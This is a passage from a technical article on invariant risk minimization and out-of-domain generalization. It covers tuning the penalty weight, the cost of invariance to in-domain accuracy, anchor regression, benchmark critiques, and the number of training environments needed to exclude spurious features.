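Krueger and colleagues used a separate validation environment in a test on financial data. They predicted whether a listed company's value would rise or fall the following year, using 37 financial indicators. Each year from 2014 to 2018 was an environment, with three used for training, one for validation and one for testing, which gives 20 combinations. They used the validation year to decide when to stop training, and kept λ at 10,000 throughout. Average accuracy was 54.6% for ERM, 55.3% for IRM and 55.5% for V-REx, and the differences were not statistically significant. It is hard to know in advance whether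 the validation year differs from the training years in the same way as the test year does.

### Tuning on another dataset

Another option is to tune λ on a different problem with available test labels and then keep it fixed. This avoids tuning on the real test environment, but it assumes that the same weight suits both problems. That is a strong assumption, because the λ needed depends on the size of the shift and the scale of the loss.

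Krueger and colleagues tuned their settings on the image collection VLCS, which combines photographs from four older datasets, and then applied them unchanged to PACS, which contains art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. On VLCS, they tried 24 combinations of batch size, learning rate and penalty weight, with weights from 0.0001 to 10, and selected by accuracy in the VLCS test environments. The selected weight was 0.1 for both IRM and V-REx.

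| Average accuracy | VLCS (used for tuning) | PACS (settings carried over) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.56% | 70.60% |
| IRM | 72.54% | 70.91% |
| V-REx | 73.30% | 71.07% |

The advantage over ERM shrank from 1.0 percentage points on VLCS to 0.3 on PACS for IRM, and from 1.7 to 0.5 for V-REx. Some of the gain on VLCS may reflect tuning on its test data, or the penalties may be less useful on PACS, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

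The method worked better in simulated robotics, where Krueger and colleagues could control how similar the tasks were. They gave the robot's controller noisy readings of its state and a noise-free copy of part of that state, multiplied by a factor. The factor was 1 and 2 in the two training environments and 3 in the test environment, so the copy was informative but its relation to the reward changed. They tuned λ on a task where a cart has to swing up a pole. They selected a weight of 1, raised to full strength after 10,000 iterations, and reused it on a walking task and a finger-spinning task, where V-REx outperformed both ERM and IRM. All three tasks had the same artificial shift, which is probably the most favourable case for transferring a weight.

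Across these experiments, the penalty weights vary by a factor of a million:

| Experiment | λ | When it reaches full strength | Data used to choose λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample program for IRMv1 | 100,000 | From the start | Not stated |
| IRMv1 on Colored MNIST | About 91,000 | After 190 steps | Not stated, probably the test environment |
| IRM and V-REx on financial data | 10,000 | After 1,000 iterations | Not stated |
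| IRM and V-REx on PACS | 0.1 | Not stated | Test environments of VLCS |
| IRM and V-REx in robotics | 1 | After 10,000 iterations | A third robotics task |

The weight of 91,000 used on Colored MNIST is almost a million times the one selected on VLCS. The experiments differ in their losses, networks and datasets, so neither weight is a sensible default for a new problem.

### Algorithms that set the weight

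Bayesian optimisation chooses hyperparameters using a statistical model of how the validation score depends on them, instead of sampling them at random. After each training run, it updates the model and picks the next setting based on the predicted score and the uncertainty of that prediction. This can save many training runs. However, it adds no assumptions about the test environment beyond those built into the validation score, so if that score comes from the training environments, it will still select the wrong λ, only in fewer runs.

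*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* treats the training risk and the invariance penalties as separate objectives. A solution is Pareto optimal if no objective can improve without another getting worse. Many solutions usually qualify, so the user specifies a preference, roughly the desired ratio between the losses. The optimiser then adjusts the weights on the objectives during training to reach that ratio. The method can also use the preference, alongside training accuracy, to select among trained models.

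This addresses the problem that a fixed weight may be too strong early in training and too weak later. But the preference is still a hyperparameter. In the two-feature example, the ratio of training risk to penalty is about 1,200 at λ = 100 and about 70,000 at λ = 1,000, and the right ratio would be no easier to guess than the right λ. A user who sets a very strong preference for invariance assumes that the test environment may differ greatly from the training environments and that the penalties measure the right kind of invariance.

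Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) treat λ as a Lagrange multiplier, a variable that measures how strongly a constraint must be weighted against the objective. Their method, OOD-TV-IRM, looks for an equilibrium between two sets of trained parameters, one that changes the predictor to lower the penalised loss and another that increases λ to raise it.

A simplified version shows what this can and cannot decide. Suppose that after each step, the algorithm increases λ by a small constant times the current penalty. In the two-feature example, the spurious weight is about c/(2λV) for large λ, so the penalty is about

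V·(c/(2λV))² = c²/(4Vλ²).

Because the penalty never reaches zero, λ never stops growing, though each doubling takes eight times as many steps as the one before. In this version, the step size and the length of training determine the final λ. The user no longer picks λ directly but still has to decide when to stop training, and validation data from the training environments would again favour stopping early.

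### A procedure for practice

With at least three environments, a practitioner can combine the more reliable parts of these approaches:

1. Write down which features are likely to be spurious and how they might change after deployment. Then set aside the environment in which they differ most from the rest. For a hospital model that might use the type of scanner as a clue, this would be a hospital with different scanners.
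2. Train with ERM on the remaining environments and note when the gap between training and validation accuracy begins to widen. This gives a first guess for when to raise the penalty.
3. Train with λ = 0 and with every power of ten from 1 to 100,000. Use three annealing lengths around the first guess and at least three random seeds for each setting, which makes 57 runs. If the best λ lies at the upper end of the range, extend the range.
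4. Discard settings that often produce a constant output.
5. Compare average accuracy over the seeds in the environment set aside. Keep ERM unless the improvement is clearly larger than the variation between seeds.
6. If possible, label a small random sample from the place where the model will be used, and test the chosen model on it once, together with ERM.

The last step needs only a few labels to detect a severe failure. With 100 examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 65% is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 30% but not from 63%. Using the sample to choose among all 57 runs is oracle selection and needs to be reported as such. A larger labelled sample may be better used for training.

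Most of the risk comes from step 1. If the held-out environment has the same spurious patterns as the others, the procedure will select a small λ with no sign of a problem. It also cannot protect against an unsuspected spurious feature that is stable across all the available environments.

Leave-one-domain-out validation ends by retraining on all the environments, which uses more data but changes the effect of a given λ. If the two-feature example gains a third training environment with a spurious covariance of −0.1, the variance V rises from 0.01 to about 0.19. The same λ then penalises the spurious feature nearly 19 times as heavily, so the value chosen in the earlier search may no longer be a good choice.

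With only two environments, setting one aside for validation leaves only one for training, so the penalty can't be used to compare environments. Researchers then have to choose λ using another dataset or labels from the place where the model will be used.

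## What invariance costs in in-domain accuracy

Discarding a spurious feature cannot reduce the minimum achievable risk in the training environments, because a predictor that has the feature can always ignore it. Discarding the feature usually raises that minimum.

With cross-entropy loss, using only the invariant features V raises the lowest achievable loss by the conditional mutual information I(Y; S | V), which is the information the spurious features S provide about the label Y beyond what V provides. In the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, the lowest achievable loss is 0.35 with both shape and colour and 0.56 with shape alone, an increase of 0.21, and the best achievable accuracy falls from 85% to 75%. The increase is much larger in Example 1, where the average squared error rises from 0.94 to 15.

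The cost is zero when the invariant features already settle the label, as the animal's shape does in the cow example.

### The break-even point on Colored MNIST

The next table gives Arjovsky and colleagues' original results. The greyscale network is an oracle because its designers knew colour was the spurious feature and removed it.

| Predictor | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
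|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Greyscale network | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

No predictor can exceed 85% accuracy on new images from the training environments, so the ERM network must have memorised some of its training labels. Memorisation accounts for about 2.4 of the 16.6 points between ERM and IRMv1. Giving up colour necessarily loses another 10, which lowers the ceiling to 75%. Of the rest, 1.5 points separate the greyscale network from that ceiling, and 2.7 separate IRMv1 from the greyscale network.

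The ceiling can be reached. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025), which uses a different method based on assumptions about the causal graph, reports a worst-case error of about 25% for a classifier that ignores colour.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the colours reverse in use. If a share q of the inputs comes from the reversed environment, the average accuracies in per cent are

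ERM: 87.4 − 70.3q

IRMv1: 70.8 − 3.9q

These are equal when q = 16.6/66.4, or 25%, and IRMv1 is more accurate only above that share. Without the memorised labels, ERM's accuracy at q = 0 would be at most 85%, and the break-even share would be about 22%. The greyscale network breaks even with ERM at 20%, so a better invariant predictor overtakes ERM at a lower share.

If only 10% of the inputs have reversed colours, ERM's average accuracy is 80.4% and IRMv1's is 70.4%, so ERM is the better choice for a user who cares about average accuracy. The worst-case criterion behind IRM does not depend on q. That makes sense if an accuracy of 17% in one hospital would be unacceptable however rare such hospitals are, or if nobody can estimate q.

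### Costs that the penalty adds

The 2.7-point gap between IRMv1 and the greyscale network comes from the method rather than from invariance. Part of IRMv1's extra risk in the two-feature example does too. At λ = 100, IRMv1 puts a weight of 0.694 on the invariant feature and 0.244 on the spurious one, and its average training risk is 0.173 higher than ERM's. Most of the increase comes from using the spurious feature less. But because the two features are uncorrelated, the best weight on the invariant feature is 0.5 whatever the weight on the spurious one. The excess weight on the invariant feature adds 0.019 to the risk in every environment, including the test environment, so this part of the increase doesn't improve robustness.

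Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, argue that losses of in-domain accuracy explain many of the disappointing results of invariance penalties. The risk in a new environment equals the risk in the training environments plus the gap between the two. A penalty that shrinks the gap will still raise the risk in the new environment if it raises the training risk by more.

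Their first evidence comes from published results on WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural shifts such as new hospitals and new cameras. ERM did better out of domain than CORAL, which matches feature covariances, on seven of nine problems. Yet CORAL had the smaller gap between in-domain and out-of-domain performance on seven of the nine. A small gap is easy to get, since a classifier that always gives the same answer can have almost none.

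Sener and Koltun propose to minimise the penalty only among predictors that already minimise the training risk. A large network has many such predictors, so the penalty can still determine which one is chosen. In practice, their optimiser lets training step t deviate from the ordinary gradient by an amount proportional to 1/√t. Early steps can therefore favour the penalty, while late steps are almost pure ERM. They prove that training still converges to a stationary point of the training risk, where its gradient is zero.

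They applied this to CORAL on seven WILDS datasets. The next table shows three of them, with the in-domain score before the out-of-domain score.

| Dataset and measure | CORAL | CORAL with the constraint | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules (average precision) | 18.4 / 17.9 | 28.3 / 25.8 | 27.8 / 27.2 |
| Camera traps (macro F1) | 43.5 / 32.8 | 48.1 / 34.6 | 47.0 / 31.0 |
| Tumour images, Camelyon17 (accuracy) | 95.4 / 59.5 | 95.5 / 75.2 | 93.2 / 70.3 |

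On the molecules, plain CORAL scored a third lower than ERM in domain. The constraint restored the in-domain score and most of the out-of-domain score, which fits the explanation well. The tumour results do not fit it, because plain CORAL was already more accurate in domain than ERM. The constraint added almost 16 points out of domain without changing in-domain accuracy, so it must have helped in some other way. Results on the tumour images vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 4 to 8 points.

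The constrained version of CORAL beat ERM out of domain on five of the seven datasets and was 0.1 points behind on a sixth, while plain CORAL beat ERM on only one. The constrained version trains more slowly because the optimiser needs a separate gradient for each environment. One pass through the tumour images took 72 minutes instead of 19. The extra time would be small for IRM, which computes these gradients anyway.

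The constraint cannot prevent the loss of in-domain accuracy that invariance requires. Sener and Koltun state that their formulation makes no sense when performance on the training environments conflicts with performance on new ones, because a predictor that ignores a strong spurious feature fails to minimise the training risk. On Colored MNIST, where colour is such a feature, the constraint barely changed V-REx's average, from 51.8% to 52.7%. The constraint suits problems where one predictor can do well in every environment, which is not possible in most of IRM's motivating examples.

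More data can also reduce the avoidable loss of accuracy. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared the out-of-domain accuracy of IRM and a greyscale oracle on an easier variant of Colored MNIST. IRM was 10 points behind the oracle with 500 training images and 2 points behind with 2,000. ERM's shortfall also fell, from 13 points to 3, so most of IRM's improvement had little to do with the penalty.

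### Guarding against shifts of limited size

A predictor can fall between ERM and full invariance by giving the spurious feature a smaller weight than ERM does. In the two-feature example, ERM and the invariant predictor both have an average risk of 0.875 when 25% of the inputs come from the test environment. A predictor that gives the spurious feature half of its ERM weight has a lower risk, 0.795, on the same mixture.

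Anchor regression, a method by Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, turns this compromise into a guarantee for linear models. It needs an anchor, an observed variable that causes the shifts, and the environment label can play this role. The method then minimises

(average variance of the residuals within an environment) + γ · (average squared mean residual of an environment).

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that are systematically too high in one environment and too low in another. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the solution minimises the worst-case risk over shifts in the same directions as those in the training data and at most √γ times as large.

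For example, let X₁ have variance 1, let Y be X₁ plus noise of variance 1, and let X₂ be Y plus noise of variance 1. The first training environment adds 1 to X₂, and the second subtracts 1. Anchor regression puts a weight of 1/(2 + γ) on X₂ and the remainder on X₁, so the weights sum to 1. The table shows the mean squared error for a shift in X₂ of size 1, as in training, and for larger shifts.

| Predictor | Weight on X₂ | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 5 |
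|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (γ = 1) | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 3.333 |
| γ = 4 | 0.167 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 1.417 |
| γ = 25 | 0.037 | 0.930 | 0.934 | 0.963 |
| Causal predictor (γ → ∞) | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Each finite γ is the best choice for a shift of size √γ. The causal predictor is never the best in this table, and would be only if the shift were unbounded. A user can therefore choose γ by estimating how much larger future shifts could be than the observed ones. The penalty weight λ of IRMv1 can't be interpreted as a shift size in this way.

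However, anchor regression accounts only for shifts in means. In Example 1, every variable has a mean of zero in both environments, so the second term is always zero and the method reduces to ordinary least squares for any γ.

Even so, the size of the shift also matters in Example 1. The ERM predictor, which relies mainly on X₂, the effect of Y, has an average squared error of 0.94 in training, and this error grows with the noise in X₂. It stays below the causal predictor's error of 15 until the variance of that noise has risen from 1 to 17.

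### Partial invariance

Anchor regression keeps some of an unstable feature. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, instead split the prediction rule into a stable part and a part that they estimate again in each new environment. They require that, for some subset of the features,

P(Yᵉ = y | Xᵉ = x) = ρ_y(x, ψᵉ(x)).

The function ρ_y is the same in every environment. The function ψᵉ can change with the environment but does not depend on the label, so a user can estimate it from unlabelled data.

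Suppose a disease raises the level of a marker in the blood. In every hospital, the marker averages 8 among ill patients of a certain age and 2 among healthy patients of that age. The share of patients of that age who are ill differs between hospitals, which violates the strict invariance condition. But if the marker averages 5 among all patients of that age in a new hospital, the share who are ill there must be (5 − 2)/(8 − 2), or 50%. Here ψᵉ is the average marker level at each age, which the new hospital can measure without diagnosing anyone, and ρ_y is the formula that converts that average into a probability.

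This recovers information that IRM would have to discard, and it works even when the mechanism that generates the label changes, which few invariance methods allow. But it needs unlabelled data from the place where it will be used, and a marker whose relation to the disease is stable and whose average differs between ill and healthy people. Extending the example to three classes requires a second marker.

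Goddard and Xiang report that their algorithm outperformed the standard and invariance-based methods they compared it with, on simulated data and on measurements from a light tunnel, an optical device built for controlled interventions. Hospital data would be a harder test because nobody controls which mechanisms change there.

### Causal features on tabular data

If real shifts were usually large enough to make up for the lost in-domain accuracy, models restricted to causal features would do better in new environments than models that use all features. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), using 16 tabular classification tasks that covered health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

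They sorted the features of each task by hand, using research literature and expert advice. In the diabetes task, where the environments are racial groups, they classed 4 of the 25 features as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A broader set of 17 arguably causal features also included obesity, diet and others that may be causes, effects or both. They classed six features, including high blood pressure and heart disease, as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes affects them.

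For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, from boosted decision trees to neural networks, with 50 hyperparameter trials per method. The main results cover 42,000 trained models. They compared the sets on accuracy in and out of domain, and on the drop between the two:

- Models with all features had the highest accuracy both in and out of domain in all 16 tasks, up to the error bars.
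- The arguably causal features did at least as well as the narrower causal set in all 16.
- Accuracy dropped significantly less with all features than with causal features in 7 tasks. The causal features had the smaller drop only in predicting hospital deaths, where the models simply predicted the more common outcome.
- Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks that had any.

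The anti-causal features have the same role as X₂ in Example 1, where they ruin the predictor. In these data they helped.

The small size of the causal sets explains part of this result. For predicting the length of a stay in intensive care, only 5 of 7,491 features counted as causal, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the majority class. A lack of information would produce this result even if causal features were perfectly stable. But the broader sets, with 1,445 features in the intensive-care task, did not beat the full sets either. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task, and none did significantly better than the full set, except for a few in a task about pupils' answers to exercises. Those few all left out the skill that the exercise tested, which almost certainly affects whether the pupil answers correctly.

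They suggest that the relation between the label and the full set of features may hardly change in such data. If the environments differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best classifier on all features is the same everywhere, and there is no spurious feature to remove. In their synthetic experiments, causal features gave the best out-of-domain accuracy only after a strong shift, which is consistent with the logic of anchor regression.

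On the eight tasks with at least two usable training environments, neither IRM nor V-REx improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about features, because Nastl and Hardt selected all models by in-domain validation accuracy, which favours a small penalty weight. They also note that earlier research suggests causal methods may help with two medical problems: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

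### When the two accuracies move in opposite directions

In the two-feature example, a weight of b on the spurious feature changes the risk by ½b² − cb, where c is the feature's covariance with the label in the environment of use. ERM raises b from 0 to 0.8, and the training risk falls all the way. What happens in a new environment depends on c:

- If c is 0.8 or more, the risk there also falls all the way.
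- If c is between 0 and 0.8, the risk falls until b reaches c and then rises.
- If c is zero or negative, the risk rises from the start.

ERM does worse than the invariant predictor only if c is below 0.4, so the spurious relation can lose half its strength before the invariant predictor does better.

Large comparisons of models had mostly found that in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy rise together. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that these studies could miss the opposite pattern because of the models they compared. Their main test used Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue images, with test images from a hospital not included in training.

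They took ten networks that differed only in their random training seed and retrained just the final layer of each, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 ERM classifiers. They then produced another 24,000 with a method that trains 24 classifiers at a time and penalises them for responding to the same features, so that each relies on different ones.

Among classifiers built on the same frozen network, out-of-domain accuracy often fell as in-domain accuracy rose. This trend was visible over a narrow range of in-domain accuracies among the ERM classifiers and was obvious among the diversified ones. With some networks, out-of-domain accuracy first rose and then fell, as in the middle case of the two-feature example. The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only classifiers with ten passes of training and pooled all ten networks, which is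 close to how an earlier study had sampled its models.

They also tested five more datasets without the diversifying method and found inverse patterns of varying strength in four. The trade-off was clear when models sorted scientific abstracts by field and the test abstracts came from a different period. It was also clear on Waterbirds, a synthetic dataset that swaps the backgrounds of land and water birds. It was slight for yearbook portraits, and in hospital readmission records the two accuracies mostly rose together. The trade-off therefore occurs in natural data, but six datasets are too few to show how common it is.

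Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data together with nuisance features can be enough to produce an inverse pattern, so the pattern alone does not prove that a model relies on a spurious feature. The trade-off on a given dataset is also not inevitable. Teney and colleagues note that methods using extra knowledge about the tumour images had already exceeded both the best in-domain and the best out-of-domain accuracy among their own models.

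### Benchmarks that cannot reward invariance

In-domain and out-of-domain accuracy usually rise together, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that benchmarks with this pattern lack the kind of shift that would make spurious features harmful. Many had taken the pattern as a sign that such features do little harm in practice.

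They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. The two-feature example has a similar threshold. ERM still beats the invariant predictor in a test environment with c = 0.5, which differs clearly from training. ERM would therefore rank first on a benchmark made of such environments even if the invariance method had worked perfectly.

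Salaudeen and colleagues then audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Most showed accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher in-domain accuracy also tended to have higher out-of-domain accuracy. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the kind of shift missing from those datasets with a model for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube does well on similar images but fails on the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

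A high average can also hide such failures within an existing benchmark. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OODSelect, a method that searches a test set for subsets of examples on which models with higher in-domain accuracy do worse. Some of the subsets it found made up more than half of the standard test set. A search for bad cases will turn up some by chance, but the examples in these subsets also shared recognisable content, which chance would not explain.

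The two lines of research disagree more about which side has the burden of proof than about the facts. Nastl and Hardt used natural shifts that could occur in practice, and they ask supporters of causal methods to produce real datasets on which those methods win. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a benchmark on which ERM wins by default provides no evidence about the rarer cases in which a shortcut fails. They recommend natural interventions, such as a pandemic, as a source of better tests. The choice of method for a particular application depends on whether a feature that helps in training could lose more than about half of its predictive strength, or start to predict the opposite, once the model is in use.

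## How many environments are needed to rule out spurious features

IRM compares only the training environments, so its predictor is reliable in new environments only if whatever is invariant in training stays invariant there. This condition can fail even with two clearly different training environments.

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, give an example with one cause and one effect of Y:

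- X₁ ← noise of variance ½
- Y ← X₁ + noise of variance ½
- X₂ ← sY + noise of variance 1

The factor s is ½ in one training environment and 2 in the other. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in both. Regressing Y on X₂ alone gives a weight of s/(s² + 1), which is 0.4 in both. Each variable alone therefore yields an invariant predictor. The two predictors also have the same total training error, since the mean squared error with X₁ is 0.5 in each environment, and with X₂ it is 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. In a test environment where s is −2, the error stays at 0.5 with X₁ but rises to 3.4 with X₂.

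This example relies on the coincidence that s = ½ and s = 2 both give a weight of 0.4. No other value of s does, so any third value would rule out X₂. With several spurious features, no coincidence is needed, because a predictor can mix them in whatever proportions look stable.

### The linear guarantee

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that enough environments close this gap for linear predictors. In their model, the label is a linear function of some invariant variables plus noise. The inputs are a linear mixture of these variables and some spurious ones, which may be correlated with the noise. The theorem states that a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all environments, provided that the training environments are in "linear general position" and that there are more than

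d − r + d/r

of them. Here d is the number of input variables and r is the rank of the representation Φ, meaning the number of independent features that it keeps.

The term d − r comes from the gradients of the risk. If one classifier on top of Φ is optimal in every environment, the gradient of the risk in each environment must lie within the d − r directions that Φ discards, because otherwise changing the classifier would lower the risk. Linear general position means that, for every predictor other than the causal one, the gradients from the different environments span more than d − r directions. Those gradients cannot all lie within the discarded directions, so only the causal predictor is left.

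Each environment gives one gradient, so spanning more than d − r directions takes at least d − r + 1 environments. The term d/r is needed because the condition must hold for every wrong predictor, and these form a family with d free parameters. Confining the gradients from E environments to d − r directions imposes r(E − d + r) equations. If there are more equations than free parameters, normally no wrong predictor satisfies them all. Rearranging r(E − d + r) > d gives the formula above.

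For 100 input variables, the formula gives:

| Features kept (r) | d − r + d/r |
|---|---|
| 1 | 199 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 50 | 52 |
| 90 | 11.1 |

A representation that keeps more of the input therefore needs fewer environments. Even so, few datasets come from 52 different hospitals, let alone 199.

Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and note that two environments were often enough in their experiments. In Example 1, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, with d = 2 and r = 1. The formula gives 3, but two environments rule out every linear predictor except the causal one and the constant zero. Arjovsky and colleagues also tried to extend the theorem to non-linear representations, but could not find a suitable version of general position.

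*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* also points out that the theorem does not connect the rank r to the representation that IRM learns, and that it does not cover what happens when there are too few environments.

### A threshold at the number of spurious features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, who wrote that paper, filled both gaps for a simple model of classification. It generates each example in three steps:

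1. Draw a label y, which is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment.
2. Draw the invariant features from a Gaussian with mean yμ_c and variance σ_c², which are the same everywhere. Draw the spurious features from a Gaussian with mean yμₑ and variance σₑ², which depend on the environment e.
3. Compute the input x from all these features with a fixed function that loses no information.

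They assume unlimited data from each environment, so that any failure comes from the objective and not from a small sample. Let dₛ be the number of spurious features and E the number of training environments. If the function in step 3 is linear and Φ is too, they prove the following:

- If E > dₛ, every representation that satisfies the IRM constraint, with a classifier other than zero, uses only invariant features. This requires some mild conditions that exclude coincidences among the means and variances.
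- If E ≤ dₛ and the spurious means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features, and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor. The solution of the IRM problem therefore uses spurious features.

With 3 invariant and 6 spurious features, this threshold is 7 environments. The formula of Arjovsky and colleagues gives 9 for a representation that keeps exactly the 3 invariant features. A proof also shows that fewer environments than the new threshold are not enough.

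Two spurious features and two training environments are enough to show the problem. Suppose both features have variance 1, the two labels are equally common, and the feature means for y = +1 are (2, 1) in one environment and (1, 2) in the other. Adding the two features and dividing by √2 gives a feature that also has variance 1 and whose mean for y = +1 is 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 in both environments.

When a feature has means ±m in the two classes and the same variance s² in both, the best classifier multiplies it by 2m/s² to get the log-odds of the label. For the normalised sum, this multiplier is 4.24 in both environments, so the same classifier is optimal in both, with 98.3% accuracy. In a test environment with mean (−2, −1), the sum has mean −2.12 and the classifier's accuracy falls to 1.7%.

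To compare this with an invariant predictor, add one invariant feature with mean y and variance 1:

| Features used | Accuracy in each training environment | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Normalised sum of the spurious features | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Both | 99.0% | 6.8% |

The predictor in the last row is the solution to both IRM and ERM. The only other information in the spurious features is the difference between them, and ERM doesn't use it either because it is independent of the label in the pooled data. Raising the penalty weight λ doesn't change the solution because the ERM predictor already has zero penalty.

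A better penalty would not help either, because the predictor in the last row satisfies the full definition of invariance on the training environments. The false solution of the two-bit problem, by contrast, passes only because IRMv1 tests invariance by rescaling the output. The predictor in the last row also has the same risk in both training environments, so V-REx does not rule it out.

Adding a third training environment with mean (2, −1) rules out the normalised sum, whose mean there is 0.71, so its best weight is 1.41 instead of 4.24. No other mixture works either, because a mixture with weights (a, b) would need 2a + b, a + 2b and 2a − b to be equal, which happens only when a and b are both zero.

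But not every third environment would work. One with mean (3, 0) gives the sum the same mean as in the other two environments, 2.12, even though its features differ from theirs. The points (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0) lie on a straight line, a kind of coincidence that the theorem's conditions exclude. When hospitals differ in only one respect, such as the age of the scanner, data from fifty of them can be no better than data from two at ruling out spurious features.

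The threshold follows from counting equations and weights. When all the variances are equal, a predictor that satisfies the invariance condition must give its spurious part the same mean in every environment. This gives E − 1 equations in dₛ weights, which have a non-zero solution whenever E ≤ dₛ. If the variances differ, the mean of the spurious part must be proportional to its variance across environments, and the threshold is the same.

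### Predictors that use only spurious features

Below the threshold, another theorem in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs a predictor that uses only spurious features, satisfies the constraint, and makes fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor. The main requirement is that the spurious mixture separates the two classes more clearly than the invariant features do. In the example above, the spurious mean of 2.12 is larger than the invariant mean of 1, so the middle row of the table does better in training than the top row.

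Adding environments only slowly weakens a predictor that mixes spurious features so that the mixture has the same mean in every environment. Suppose that all variances are 1 and that the spurious means of the E environments are orthogonal, each with length m. The best such mixture then has mean m/√E. If m = 5 and the invariant mean has length 1, then with 24 environments and at least 24 spurious features, a purely spurious predictor is still more accurate in training than the invariant one.

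Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested the threshold by training IRM on simulated data with 3 invariant and 6 spurious features. The invariant features allowed an accuracy of 71.9%, and the spurious ones allowed 99.8% while their usual relation to the label held. With up to 6 environments, IRM mostly behaved like ERM and failed when that relation was reversed. With 7 or more, its accuracy under the reversal was much higher and close to that of the best invariant predictor. This agrees with the theorem, though IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless λ and the learning rate were carefully tuned. In a few runs IRM found the invariant solution with only 6 environments, perhaps because the false solution is then a single point that the optimiser can miss.

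The threshold also helps explain why two environments suffice on Colored MNIST, where colour is the only spurious feature. In photographs, the background, the lighting and the camera may all be spurious, and each can correspond to many features. Nobody can count these features in advance, so practitioners cannot use the theorem to decide how many environments to collect.

### Methods that need fewer environments

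The linear threshold is a property of the IRM constraint, not of the data. In *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) solve almost the same problem with only two environments. Their method, ISR-Cov, computes the covariance matrix of the inputs with label +1 in each environment and subtracts one matrix from the other. The invariant features have the same covariance in both environments, so this part cancels and the remainder comes from the spurious features. The directions in which the difference is zero therefore contain only invariant information, and ordinary training on them gives the best invariant predictor.

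This method needs the variance of the spurious features to differ between the two environments. In the example with means (2, 1) and (1, 2), all variances are 1, so the difference is zero in every direction and the method learns nothing. A companion method, ISR-Mean, compares class means instead and needs dₛ + 1 environments, as IRM does. Unlike IRM, it finds the stable directions by a standard matrix decomposition, so it has no local minima.

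Wang and colleagues tested ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov on simulated data with 5 invariant and 5 spurious features. On the problems with differing variances, ISR-Cov matched an oracle when given two environments. ISR-Mean matched it reliably when given six or more, and IRMv1 needed even more on some of the problems.

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (*Iterative Feature Matching*, 2021) allow the spurious features to have almost any covariance matrix, as long as it contains some random variation. They first show that this extra variety does not prevent IRM from failing. For a predictor that uses only spurious features, each environment's constraint is again an ellipsoid through the origin. With as many environments as spurious features, the ellipsoids generally meet in an even number of points. The origin is one of them, so there is at least one other, which corresponds to a predictor that uses spurious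 features.

Their own algorithm divides the environments into groups and uses a new group in each round. It keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose covariance, given the label, is the same throughout that group. A spurious combination that matches by chance in one group is unlikely to match in the next. Each round removes a constant fraction of the remaining spurious features, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of dₛ. If each round removes half, for example, going from 1,000 spurious features to one takes about ten rounds, each with a modest group of environments, whereas IRM would need 1,001 environments.

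Both methods need fewer environments than IRM because they make a stronger assumption, that the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment once the label is known. IRM does not require this. In Example 1, the variance of X₁ at a given value of Y rises from 5 to 10 between the environments, so a method that matches covariances would reject X₁, even though it is the causal variable.

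### Non-linear representations

The counting argument does not hold for neural networks, because a non-linear representation can treat different regions of the input space differently. The counterexample that motivated IRMv2 comes from a theorem about this in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. It hides the spurious features on nearly all training inputs.

Suppose there are 1,000 spurious features, each with variance 1. The spurious part of a training input typically lies about √1,000 ≈ 32 units from the mean for its class and environment. Draw a ball of radius 39 around each of these means. The false predictor works as follows:

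- Inside the balls, it uses only the invariant features.
- Outside them, it uses all the features and gives the same output as ERM.

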